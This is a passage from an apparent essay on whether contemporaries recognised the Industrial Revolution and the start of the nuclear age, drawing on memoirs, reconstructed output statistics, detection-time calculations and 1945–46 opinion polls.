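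Bennett wrote this at the end of his life, so it is good evidence that things had changed but poor evidence of whether he recognized this in, say, 1810. Like the people in Fischhoff and Beyth's study, he may have misremembered his earlier views. Some of the comparisons also fall partly outside the period. James Hawker, a poacher who scoffed at the idea that farm labourers had been happier "60 years ago", was born in 1836, near the end of the Industrial Revolution by the usual dates, so he was comparing his old age with the 1840s or later.

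The people who wrote autobiographies were not typical either. They had survived, they had learned to write, and most of them were men. A weaver who lost his trade to a power loom and died in a workhouse was less likely to leave a book. Men who had risen in the world had more reason to tell their story, and to tell it as one of progress. AIER's essay presents the autobiographies as an answer to Engels and other critics of industrialization but does not discuss these limits.

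Still, the memoirs have some value as evidence. Old people often remember their youth as better than it was, but the great majority of these writers remembered theirs as worse than their later lives. Faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain so much agreement among people who mostly did not know each other. Their lives seem to have really improved, though few of them would have known how much of the improvement came from machines.

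Workers often spoke much more angrily at the time than in their later autobiographies. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites smashed stocking frames in the Midlands and shearing machines in Yorkshire, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. By the 1830s the campaign to limit the factory day to ten hours had become a mass movement. These protests are consistent with the autobiographies, since people can fight a change that threatens them and later be glad of some of its results. They also show that working people already recognized that machinery was important.

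### How the Industrial Revolution got its name

The English phrase "industrial revolution" became common only at the end of the nineteenth century. *The classical economists* treats this as indirect evidence that contemporaries did not recognize the significance of the change, but the history of the phrase suggests that the delay had more to do with vocabulary than with recognition.

The phrase "industrial revolution" probably began in French. Reference works often credit the first use to Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French diplomat, in a letter of 1799, but they usually don't quote enough of it to show what he meant. The evidence is firmer from the 1820s. In 1827 the newspaper *Le Moniteur universel* used "Grande Révolution Industrielle" in a headline about changes in French industry. Coleman (1989) explains in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* that most of these early uses were little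 more than figures of speech comparing new machines with the political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui went further in 1837, when he wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England, and two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to it.

Friedrich Engels was the first to treat the Industrial Revolution as a major historical event. He had arrived in Manchester in 1842, aged 22, to work in his father's firm. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), he wrote that it was well known that the steam engine and the cotton machines had started an industrial revolution. He thought it was as important for England as the political revolution was for France and the philosophical revolution for Germany. He saw that the change was enormous, but wrongly expected England's workers to rise in a violent revolution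 before long.

He wrote in German, and no English translation appeared until 1887. John Stuart Mill used the phrase once in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), writing that opening a country to foreign trade sometimes worked "a complete industrial revolution". In later editions he weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". The economist W. S. Jevons also used it once, in 1865. The phrase began to spread in English only after Arnold Toynbee, a young Oxford lecturer, gave lectures under that title in 1881 and 1882. He died in 1883, and his friends and students published the lectures the following year.

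Coleman gives two reasons why English speakers were slow to adopt the term "industrial revolution". After 1789 the word "revolution" reminded them of mobs and guillotines, which did not seem to fit a set of technical improvements. "Industry" still usually meant hard work, so the phrase would have sounded odd. People wrote instead about "manufactures" or "the manufacturing system". Edward Baines expressed nearly the same idea without the term in 1835, when he wrote that the textile inventions had caused "as great a revolution in manufactures as the invention of printing effected in literature".

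Corfield points out that diseases exist before doctors name them, and that unicorns have a name but do not exist. The many eighteenth-century remarks she has collected about economic and social revolutions are enough to show that the lack of a fixed phrase before Toynbee is not evidence that people missed the change.

These remarks need some caution, though, because people used "revolution" for many kinds of change. The essayist Joseph Addison found "a very great revolution" in good manners in 1711, and Daniel Defoe wrote of a revolution in trade in 1728. A humorist described "very extraordinary revolutions" in dress in 1754, and a writer in 1767 thought no revolution had ever been more astonishing than the one in England's roads and canals. A speaker who used the word about cotton therefore did not necessarily think cotton would change the world. Combe and Southey are more convincing because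 they said what had changed, how, and how much it mattered.

### Who expected the growth to last?

People could think the change was huge and still expect it to run out, as the economists did. Wrigley argues in a VoxEU column that Karl Marx's generation was the first to appreciate fully that output would probably keep rising. Marx was born in 1818, so by this account full understanding came around the 1840s.

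The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay foresaw a century of growth in 1830. Robert Southey had published a set of imaginary conversations the year before, in which he blamed manufacturing for the misery of the poor. Macaulay attacked the book in the January issue of the *Edinburgh Review*. He asked what readers would say if he predicted that by 1930 these islands would have fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day, with machines built on undiscovered principles in every house. He remarked that many people would think such a prediction insane. Britain and Ireland had about 49 million people in 1931, and many of their houses had electric light and a wireless set, roughly the kind of machines he had described.

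Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, expected progress to continue. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he argued that knowledge, unlike physical forces, grows stronger as it spreads further from its origin, because every discovery makes others easier. He thus attributed growth to ideas, which no fixed supply of land could limit. He also saw that coal might one day run short, and suggested that people could use the tides and that Icelanders might eventually make power from their volcanic heat and export it. J. A. Etzler, a German engineer living in America, took a similar hope much too far. In a book he published in Pittsburgh in about 1833, he promised that the powers of nature and machinery would create a paradise without labour.

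Most economists were still not persuaded that growth could last. Mill's *Principles* contained a chapter on the stationary state, which he thought was never far away for a rich country, though unlike Ricardo he rather looked forward to it. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons understood better than anyone before him how much Britain's growth depended on coal. He concluded that growth could not continue for long at the same rate, because miners would have to dig deeper and coal would become more expensive. His argument had the same form as Ricardo's, with a fixed supply of coal in place of a fixed supply of land. British coal output did peak, in 1913, but by then oil and electricity were spreading and the economy kept growing.

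People noticed the machines of the Industrial Revolution by the 1780s, and by the 1820s prime ministers were calling the change enormous. But for decades after that, only a minority expected the growth to last, even among those who had studied the economy most closely.

The economists reasoned carefully, even though they were wrong. Ricardo could explain why growth should stop, and his explanation fitted everything that had happened before. Macaulay mostly relied on the trend. He asked why, when we see nothing but improvement behind us, we should expect nothing but deterioration ahead. A Dutch merchant who reasoned the same way in 1650, when his country was the richest in Europe, would have been wrong, because its growth largely stalled within a few decades.

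## Reconstructed statistics: could anyone have measured the Industrial Revolution?

Neither Macaulay nor Ricardo could check how fast the British economy was growing, because nobody had measured it. The government published its first official estimates of national income only in 1941, and historians have had to reconstruct the earlier figures. From their work, we can estimate how long someone living at the time, with the same figures, would have needed to see growth speeding up. It would probably have taken between several decades and several centuries for output per head, but perhaps less than twenty years for cotton.

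In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011) built the first yearly series of economic output for that period from whatever records survived. For farming, they multiplied the area under crops by yields from farm accounts, and used sales at London's Smithfield market to fill gaps in the number of animals. They estimated industrial output partly from the duties on soap, candles, hides and paper, and printers' output from the number of new book titles. Where they had nothing better, they made assumptions, such as that domestic service grew in line with population. They then weighted farming, industry and services by their shares of the economy and added them up.

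### How the estimates fell

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first thorough attempt to measure Britain's growth in *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* (1962). They found that after 1785 output per head began to rise more than three times as fast as in the rest of the century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut these estimates heavily. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, reports that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 according to Deane and Cole, but by only 29% according to Crafts. Estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century had hardly changed, so slower growth meant that Britain must have started out richer, with total output in 1760 about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed.

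Some of the growth in older estimates came from faulty weights. Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial output used series that covered only 56% of industry and scaled them up to represent the whole. Suppose that cotton and iron made up 13% of industry and grew by 8% a year, while everything else grew by 1%. Industry as a whole would have grown by 1.9% a year. Hoffmann's method would give cotton and iron a weight of 23% and put total industrial growth at 2.6%, because it assumes that they made up the same share of the missing industries as of the covered ones. In Deane and Cole's figures for commerce in the early nineteenth century, an unsuitable price index made growth implausibly fast.

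The table shows yearly growth according to Crafts in 1985, Crafts and Harley in 1992, and Broadberry and his colleagues in 2011:

| Period | Total output (1992) | Total output (2011) | Output per head (1985) | Output per head (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.66% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.83% | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.57% | 0.35% | 0.57% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.59% | 0.52% | 0.16% |
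| 1830–1870 | – | 2.49% | – | 1.31% |

These figures are rough. The 0.16% for 1801–1830 becomes 0.41% when calculated from ten-year averages instead of single years at each end. For farming between 1760 and 1780, the older estimate is 0.13% a year and the newer one 0.83%. *British economic growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) extends the same team's yearly series back to the thirteenth century and shows a slow upward trend long before the factories. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who worked from incomes instead of output, thinks people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no better off than people four hundred years earlier. In a later paper, Crafts accepts that industry was already larger in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed, which means that output per industrial worker grew faster than he once thought, but he still considers the slow-growth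 account basically right.

### Good years and bad years

Growth of half a percent a year is small compared with ordinary year-to-year changes in output. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) reports that British output per head rose in 52% of the years from 1700 to 1750 (26 of 50) and in 54% of the years from 1750 to 1800 (27 of 50).

In years when the economy grew, growth averaged 2.85% in the first half of the century and 2.47% in the second. The economy still did better overall in the second half because its bad years did less damage, so anyone who expected a run of spectacular years to mark a turning point would have been looking for the wrong sign.

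If yearly growth followed a bell curve, these figures imply that its standard deviation (a measure of how much single years differ from the average) was about 3.5 percentage points before 1750 and about 3 points after.

### How many years of figures it would take

Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of s and its true average rises by d. Someone who averages n years of growth will typically be off by s divided by the square root of n, because good and bad years partly cancel out. By the usual rule of thumb, a rise stands out once it is twice that error, which takes (2s/d)² years. If s is 3 percentage points, a rise of 1 point takes 36 years to stand out, and a rise of half a point takes four times as long, or 144 years.

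Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, looked for structural breaks, meaning lasting shifts in growth as distinct from passing jumps, in the series that starts in 1270. They put one in total output after 1781 and one in output per head after 1822. The formula gives the following waits for their figures and for the earlier ones, with s at 3 points throughout:

| Estimate | Growth before | Growth after | Rise in points | Years needed |
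|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head, 1985 estimates, from 1780 | 0.31% | 0.35% | 0.04 | 22,500 |
| Output per head, 2011 estimates, from 1780 | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0.26 | about 530 |
| Output per head, 2016 estimates, from 1823 | 0.27% | 1.03% | 0.76 | 62 |
| Total output, 1992 estimates, from 1780 | 0.69% | 1.38% | 0.69 | 76 |
| Total output, 2011 estimates, from 1780 | 0.66% | 1.57% | 0.91 | 43 |
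| Total output, 2016 estimates, from 1782 | 0.60% | 2.04% | 1.44 | 17 |

By this calculation, nobody alive in 1800 could have detected the rise in output per head, and even the much larger rise after 1822 would not have been detectable until about 1885. In the 2011 figures, about 70% of the acceleration in total output, which seems easier to detect, came from faster population growth, and Malthus would have expected that to end badly. The estimate of 17 years to detect this acceleration is also too short, because the 2.04% growth rate is an average for 1782 to 1913 and includes decades of faster growth that a person in 1799 had not yet seen.

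The formula also understates the wait because it assumes that the observer knows the past average exactly. With only the 60 years of figures from 1700 to 1760, an observer's average could easily be wrong by nearly 0.8 points. A rise of half a point would then never stand out, however long the person watched, and a rise of 1 point would take 90 years to stand out instead of 36. A rise exactly twice the typical error also has only an even chance of standing out on time, because random variation is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it.

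### If output bounced back after bad harvests

The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of the previous year's, which would mean that a bad harvest lowers output permanently. In reality, the crop after a failed harvest was usually closer to normal, so years of unusually high growth tended to follow years of heavy loss.

This makes the change much easier to detect. If output always recovered fully within a year, the errors would cancel instead of accumulating, and the wait would fall to 2s/d years, or 12 years for a rise of half a point and 6 for a rise of 1 point. Crafts and Mills find a slower recovery, with about half of a shock to output per head remaining after one year and less than a fifth after five. At that speed, a rise of half a point would take roughly 19 years to detect, and the 0.26-point rise in the 2011 estimates would take about 36 years instead of 530.

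The answer depends heavily on whether the economy returned to a steady path. Crafts and Mills have good evidence that it did, but they needed more than six centuries of figures, and they chose the dates of the breaks in the trend by eye, starting from existing histories. When they used a method that lets the trend drift gradually, the differences in growth between periods were never statistically significant. A contemporary would have had much less reason to be confident that a bad year would pass. War or a long slump in trade could also depress the economy for several years in a row, which lengthens the wait.

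### Cotton and the districts around Manchester

Single industries changed far more sharply than the country did. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, used a test that tries every possible year as the date of a break and keeps the one where the change is clearest. For cotton yarn it picks 1781, when growth went from 3.1% a year to 7.9%. Pereira does not say how much cotton output varied from year to year, so any calculation needs a guess:

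| Assumed standard deviation for cotton | Years needed | Break visible by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 1785 |
| 10 points | 17 | 1798 |
| 15 points | 39 | 1820 |

Cotton was probably more erratic than the whole economy because it depended on one imported crop and on foreign customers, so the middle row seems more realistic than the first. Even in the last row, the break becomes visible before Huskisson's speech of 1824. Most people would not have needed the formula to notice the change, since an industry growing 3.1% a year becomes 1.8 times as large in twenty years, while one growing 7.9% a year becomes 4.6 times as large.

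The same change is barely visible in the national figures. Cotton made up about 7% of industry in the 1770s and 1780s, and industry was about a third of the economy, so cotton was a little over 2% of total output. A 4.8-point increase in cotton's growth rate therefore added roughly 0.1 points to total growth. Detecting an increase that small in national statistics would take about 3,000 years.

Pereira argues that the acceleration was not confined to cotton and iron, since most of the industries he tested show a break in the last quarter of the century. He may be right, but many of the changes were too small for anyone to have seen. Annual growth rose from 0.6% to 1.6% in woollen cloth and from 1.4% to 1.7% in paper. If their output varied as much as the national total, the change in woollen cloth would have taken 36 years to detect and the change in paper 400. Coal allowed Britain to grow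 past the economists' limit, but its output rose too steadily to show a break before 1800.

What people noticed also depended on where they lived. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, quotes the historian François Crouzet's view that the revolution happened in "a few small districts of England", such as south Lancashire and the Black Country near Birmingham. East Anglia and Cornwall did not industrialize. Komlos also cites an estimate that the modern sector employed fewer than a fifth of all workers as late as 1841. In 1800, a Manchester spinner who said the world had changed and a Norfolk clergyman who saw no such change would both have been right about their own surroundings, though more places were like Norfolk than like Manchester.

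### What people could count at the time

All these calculations assume the observer has yearly growth rates, which nobody had at the time. A few people had estimated the nation's income for a single year, as Gregory King did for 1688, but two such estimates made decades apart reveal little about growth without a reliable measure of prices. Britain did not hold its first census until 1801. In 1780 the minister Richard Price was still arguing that England's population had fallen since 1688, and his opponents had no count to refute him. Modern reconstructions from parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials indicate that it rose throughout Price's adult life. Without a population figure, nobody could have calculated output per head even if they had known total output. Firm figures for the use of farmland came even later, in 1871.

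Some of the raw data existed at the time. Clerks were already recording the duties on soap, candles and hides that Broadberry and his colleagues would later use, and customs officers recorded foreign trade. Cotton was the easiest large industry to follow, because Britain grew none and every bale came through a port. Trade figures could be misleading, though. By Pereira's test, total exports stagnated until 1781 and then grew by 5.3% a year, but Britain was then at war with its American colonies, so some of that growth was only recovery from the war.

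Better national figures might even have made the change harder to see. *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* itself warned that national totals could obscure what mattered in an economy of this kind. An official who compiled output per head every year from 1760 would probably have told Parliament in 1800 that nothing unusual had happened, while a visitor to a spinning mill would have had a better idea of what was coming.

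### Weak data or poor judgment?

The economists' silence about national growth is therefore easy to excuse. When Smith died in 1790, and when Malthus published his *Essay* in 1798, the rise in output per head was too small to detect with any figures they could have had. Crafts and Mills date the break to 1822, and Ricardo died the next year.

According to Wrigley, Smith thought that Britain was following a path the Netherlands had already taken, and Wrigley thinks he was right. About 40% of Dutch workers were in farming in the 1670s, and about 40% of English men were in 1800. A third of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 or more in 1700, a larger share than in England a century later. Dutch growth had then stalled, so a careful person comparing the two countries in 1776 had good reason to expect that Britain's would too.

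Overlooking cotton is harder to excuse. When Smith revised his book in 1784, growth in cotton output would barely have stood out, though he could have visited a mill. Ricardo did not have that excuse when he gave machinery a minor part in his account in 1817. By then the industry had been growing rapidly for more than thirty years, and anyone could look up its imports.

Even perfect statistics might not have changed his mind, because he could have accepted every figure in these tables without giving up his claim about the future. By 1865 Jevons could look back on seven censuses and more than forty years of faster growth, and he was still pessimistic about how long it could last. The economists missed the rise in national growth mainly because they lacked data, but their theory led them to expect it to end.

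## Opinion surveys and the press: the start of the nuclear age

Pollsters were already at work when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, so we can count opinions about this turning point instead of relying on a handful of writers. The idea of an atomic bomb had also been public long before anyone built one. Physicists had known since about 1903 that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy, and they had argued ever since about whether anyone would release it.

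### Forty years of forecasts

In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells turned the idea into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. He set the crucial discovery in 1933 and the war in the 1950s. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, Rutherford told American scientists in 1914 that such control over the atom did not look at all promising.

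Newspapers were more hopeful. Early in the century they claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car round the earth. In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and one newspaper promised the end of tiresome manual labour. Rutherford replied in September 1933 that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine".

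His reasoning was sound. Each lithium atom that split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for atoms and particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. Even at just 20,000 electron volts per proton, the experimenters would have used more than 100,000 times the energy they got back. Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had predicted in 1924 that scientists would succeed eventually, but only after people had travelled to the moon. A sceptic who said "not yet" every year from 1903 would have been right for more than thirty years.

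Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in London, found a way around Rutherford's arithmetic. The moonshine remark had irritated him and reminded him of Wells's novel. While walking in London, he realized that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, the reaction would spread by itself without a continued supply of energy. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The mechanism was right, but the elements he proposed, first beryllium and then indium, were wrong. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

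### The reception of fission in 1939

Szilard gave up just as two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, were making the discovery he needed. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few for a chemical reaction. Bohr carried the news to America, and he and Enrico Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939. After learning of the discovery, Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

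Some physicists saw the importance of fission within hours. On the night of 25 January, John Dunning of Columbia University, who had just confirmed the result, wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that if the splitting atoms gave off neutrons, the reaction might sustain itself. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. When he saw the evidence a few hours later, he suggested within minutes that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. In a letter quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Szilard told the banker Lewis Strauss of "a very sensational new development".

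Dunning's notebook is stronger evidence than the memories physicists gave decades later. One former Berkeley student summed up his first reaction as "Bombs", while another remembered thinking of an energy machine. Either may be right, but both gave their accounts after they knew what had happened. Frisch's recollection is more convincing because it is unflattering. He said he had not thought of a chain reaction, and that when a colleague suggested one, he replied that it could not work, because otherwise there would be no uranium deposits left in the ground.

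By April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that each split atom released two or more neutrons. If two of these neutrons each split another atom, the number of atoms splitting would double at each step, and about eighty doublings would use up a kilogram of uranium. Bohr still thought nobody could build a bomb, because only a rare form of uranium would work and separating enough of it "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was close to right about the effort, but he did not expect a country to make it. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, cost two billion dollars.

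Newspapers covered this prominently. On 28 January the Washington *Evening Star* announced on its front page the most powerful atomic blast ever achieved, though its reporter added that the finding had no present significance as a source of power. In May a *New York Times* writer claimed, greatly exaggerating, that a tiny amount of the rare form of uranium would blow a hole in the earth a hundred miles across. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable.

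The discovery's scientific importance was also clear very early. *Nuclear Fission* (1940), an article from Bell Laboratories, observed that it normally takes ten to fifty years to tell which development in physics was the most important of its year. With fission, many people had felt sure within weeks. Physicists recognized its importance about a month after the discovery in December 1938.

But the amounts people were willing to spend suggest that few expected a bomb soon. The US Navy offered $1,500 for research in 1939, mainly because an engine that needed no oxygen would suit submarines. In October Union Carbide refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. In a letter drafted by Szilard, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that one bomb might destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aeroplane. The letter led to a grant of $6,000. Opinion changed in the spring of 1940,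 when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare form of uranium instead of tons. After that, governments put far more money into the work and kept it secret, so the public heard little more until 1945.

### August 1945

President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after it happened, in a statement that officials had largely drafted in advance. He said the bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT (later estimates put it at about 15,000) and threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". He also said that the release of atomic energy "ushers in a new era in man's understanding of nature's forces", in a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"*. He added that atomic energy might one day supplement coal, oil and falling water as sources of power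 but could not yet compete with them.

That evening the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told listeners that "we have created a Frankenstein", and that before long someone could turn an improved version against the United States. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) collects many such reactions. On 7 August the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wrote that science might have handed a ruined earth to the ants. The next day the *Milwaukee Journal* printed a map of Milwaukee overlaid with circles showing the destruction at Hiroshima. The magazine editor Norman Cousins spent the night of 6 August writing an essay, "Modern Man Is Obsolete", which argued that only a world government could save humanity. A mother in New York State who had just had her second son wrote six days later that her boys would live "on a keg of dynamite".

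These reactions show that people understood something about the future, because in August 1945 no other country had an atomic bomb and the United States had very few. But Boyer chose them because they are striking, and editorial writers may not have represented the public.

Talk of a new era spread at once. In its first issue after the announcement, TIME's *Birth of an Era* said "the age of atomic force" had begun. A paperback called *The Atomic Age Opens* was on sale before the end of the month. By 1947 the Manhattan telephone directory listed 45 companies with "atomic" in their names, including the Atomic Undergarment Company. By then, talk of an atomic age was weaker evidence that the speaker had recognized a turning point, as Koselleck's account of talk about new eras would suggest.

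### What the first polls asked

Gallup began asking Americans about the bomb within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. Between 10 and 15 August 1945, 85% approved of its use on Japanese cities, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion, according to Gallup (2005). The Pew Research Center notes that the interviews were face to face. Later that month, 69% called the development of the bomb a good thing and 17% a bad thing. Interviewers at the time filled quotas by sex, age and class instead of choosing people at random, so the figures could be off by several percentage points.

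Neither question measures whether people recognized a turning point. Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, and many people credited the bomb with ending the war, so they could approve of it without thinking that it had changed the world. Someone who thought the bomb was a bad thing might have considered it more important than anyone else did.

Other polls from that autumn are more useful because they recorded people's predictions. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) compiled results from organizations that surveyed national cross-sections. The American figures in the table come from Gallup, *Fortune* magazine and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC).

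| Question, late 1945 | Answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How long before another country develops the bomb without American help? (*Fortune*) | Under five years 52.7%, about five 12.9%, longer 11.7%, never 4.5% | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 |
| Which country will probably be first? (*Fortune*) | Russia 40.4%, Germany 28.5%, Britain 8.9%, Japan 7.4% | The Soviet Union |
| How much danger is there of its use against the United States within 25 years? (NORC) | Very real 59%, slight 24%, none 10% | Nobody had used it by 1970 |
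| Does the bomb make another world war more or less likely? (Gallup) | Less 47%, more 18%, no difference 20% | No world war since |
| Will atomic energy supply power for industry within ten years? (Canada) | Yes 37%, no 24%, undecided 39% | A small Soviet power station opened in 1954 |

The public did well on the first question. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. Just over half of *Fortune*'s respondents correctly said less than five. Their reasons may not have been good, since more than a quarter expected the newly defeated and occupied Germany to build the next bomb.

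The answers about war are harder to judge, because the 59% who saw a very real danger may have been right even though the 25 years passed safely. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, reported that Kennedy had put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

Gallup also asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country over the next year. Jobs came first with 42%, followed by strikes with 32%, and only 2% said controlling the atomic bomb. Because the question was about the coming year, people could worry about the bomb and still name a more immediate problem. A worker whose arms factory was closing had good reason to think first about employment. In a NORC poll that December, 83% saw a very real danger that atomic bombs would kill most of the world's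 city people if there were another world war.

### Knowing, judging and worrying in 1946

The best study came the following summer, when the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A committee under the sociologist Leonard Cottrell arranged national surveys in June, before the tests, and in August, after them. Each survey combined ordinary polling with longer interviews in which people explained their answers. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues published the full findings in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (1947). Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart presented them in a shorter book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948).

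Eberhart (1947) reported from the interviews that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, while a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in general terms such as working for peace. About one person in fourteen had no radio and read no newspaper or magazine. Since only 2 per cent had not heard of the bomb, most of these people must have heard of it too, presumably through conversation.

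Almost everyone also emphasized the bomb's destructiveness, and only about 1% said that people had exaggerated the danger. Many were surprised that the Bikini bombs had not sunk more ships, but they still considered the bomb unlike any other weapon. The study included no question about whether a new age had begun, so it cannot show how many people would have called the bomb a turning point. Believing that a weapon can destroy a city is a narrower judgment than calling it a turning point, though for a weapon the two are close.

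Far fewer people were worried. The interviewers asked people how worried they thought the country was about the bomb, then how worried they were themselves. Half said they were not worried at all, many others said they worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Some may have been reluctant to admit fear to a stranger, but only one in seven of the unworried denied the threat, for example by saying that no other country could make the bomb. Many of the rest thought that worrying would do no good or that officials should deal with the matter. One knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." A man who picked apples for a dollar a bushel said he had everything he needed.

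A poll that measured only worry would therefore have badly underestimated how many people recognized the bomb's power. Polls about AI carry the same risk. Like the apple picker, some of the Venetians who never mentioned the printing press may have known it was a great invention but been busy with other things.

People understood less about what would follow. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries had the bomb, because American scientists "always" kept ahead. A quarter thought there was no defence, and a third had no opinion. No country has since built a defence that could reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Many people also held inconsistent beliefs, telling interviewers that the bomb kept the peace because only America had it, and then that other countries would have it soon.

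### Seversky, Blackett and Brodie

A few well-informed people thought the public had overreacted. Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer and a leading advocate of air power, inspected Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 and published "Atomic Bomb Hysteria" in *Reader's Digest* in February 1946. He argued that Hiroshima had burned so completely because it was built of wood, and that about 200 bombers carrying incendiaries could have done the same damage. He also claimed that the same bomb dropped on New York or Chicago would have done no more harm than one very large conventional bomb.

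The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, gave his comparison some support in June 1946, when it estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 bombers with conventional loads. But the atomic attack had taken one bomber, so the same figure could also be used to argue that the bomb was important. The survey contradicted him about American cities, judging that most buildings there could not have withstood an atomic bomb a mile away.

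The British physicist Patrick Blackett made a stronger case in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize. His book *Fear, War and the Bomb* is best known for suggesting that the United States had used the bomb partly with the Soviet Union in mind. Boyer recounts that most American reviewers angrily rejected this view. Blackett also argued that atomic bombing alone was unlikely to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union within the next five years. The Allies had dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, whose arms production kept rising until mid-1944. He estimated that it would have taken several hundred atomic bombs to do as much damage.

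For those five years he was probably right. The United States had only about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948. The following year a secret American military study, the Harmon report, concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. In 1945, 36% of the public had agreed that atomic bombs could defeat a nation in one blow, while 49% had disagreed. College graduates were more sceptical than others.

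Blackett's calculation soon went out of date. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and by 1967 it had some 31,000 nuclear weapons. Neither Seversky nor Blackett made a foolish argument about the weapons that existed when he wrote. Seversky in particular went wrong by treating the first bombs as a guide to what the technology could do.

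In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited and partly wrote, the Yale political scientist Bernard Brodie argued that even very good defences would not be enough against atomic bombs. On their best day against German flying bombs in 1944, London's defences shot down 97 out of 101, but if the other four had carried atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought this a success. Brodie thought that between one and ten bombs could destroy any city, and that other countries would be able to make them in quantity within five to ten years. A government that expected to lose its own cities in return would then have little to gain from attacking. He concluded that the American military establishment had previously existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

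These forecasts have held up well. The Soviet Union had its first bomb in three years and a growing stockpile within ten, and both sides came to rely on their ability to retaliate. Within a year of Hiroshima, Brodie had reached the fourth grade of recognition, understanding where the change would lead. It is less certain that the threat of retaliation prevented an attack, because luck and a growing reluctance to be the first to use the bomb again may also explain why neither country attacked.

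### Atomic cars and other forecasts

People were much less accurate about peaceful uses. Within hours of Truman's announcement, newspapers and magazines were describing atomic cars and planes, limitless power, medical wonders and a life of leisure. That winter a witness told a Senate committee that atomic energy might bring an industrial revolution in about twelve years. Twelve years later, in 1957, the first full-scale American atomic power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with enough capacity to supply a medium-sized town.

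Lewis Strauss, the banker to whom Szilard had written in 1939, became chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission and in 1954 looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". Szilard had told him in 1939 that he did not think power from fission would pay, though he expected fission to produce bombs and useful radioactive materials for medicine. Szilard's early guess was better than Strauss's later one. Strauss and others concentrated on the cost of fuel, but most of the cost of atomic power is in building the station. If fuel makes up 30% of an electricity bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only 30%. Atomic power has still mattered, reaching about 17% of the world's electricity in the 1990s before falling to around 9%.

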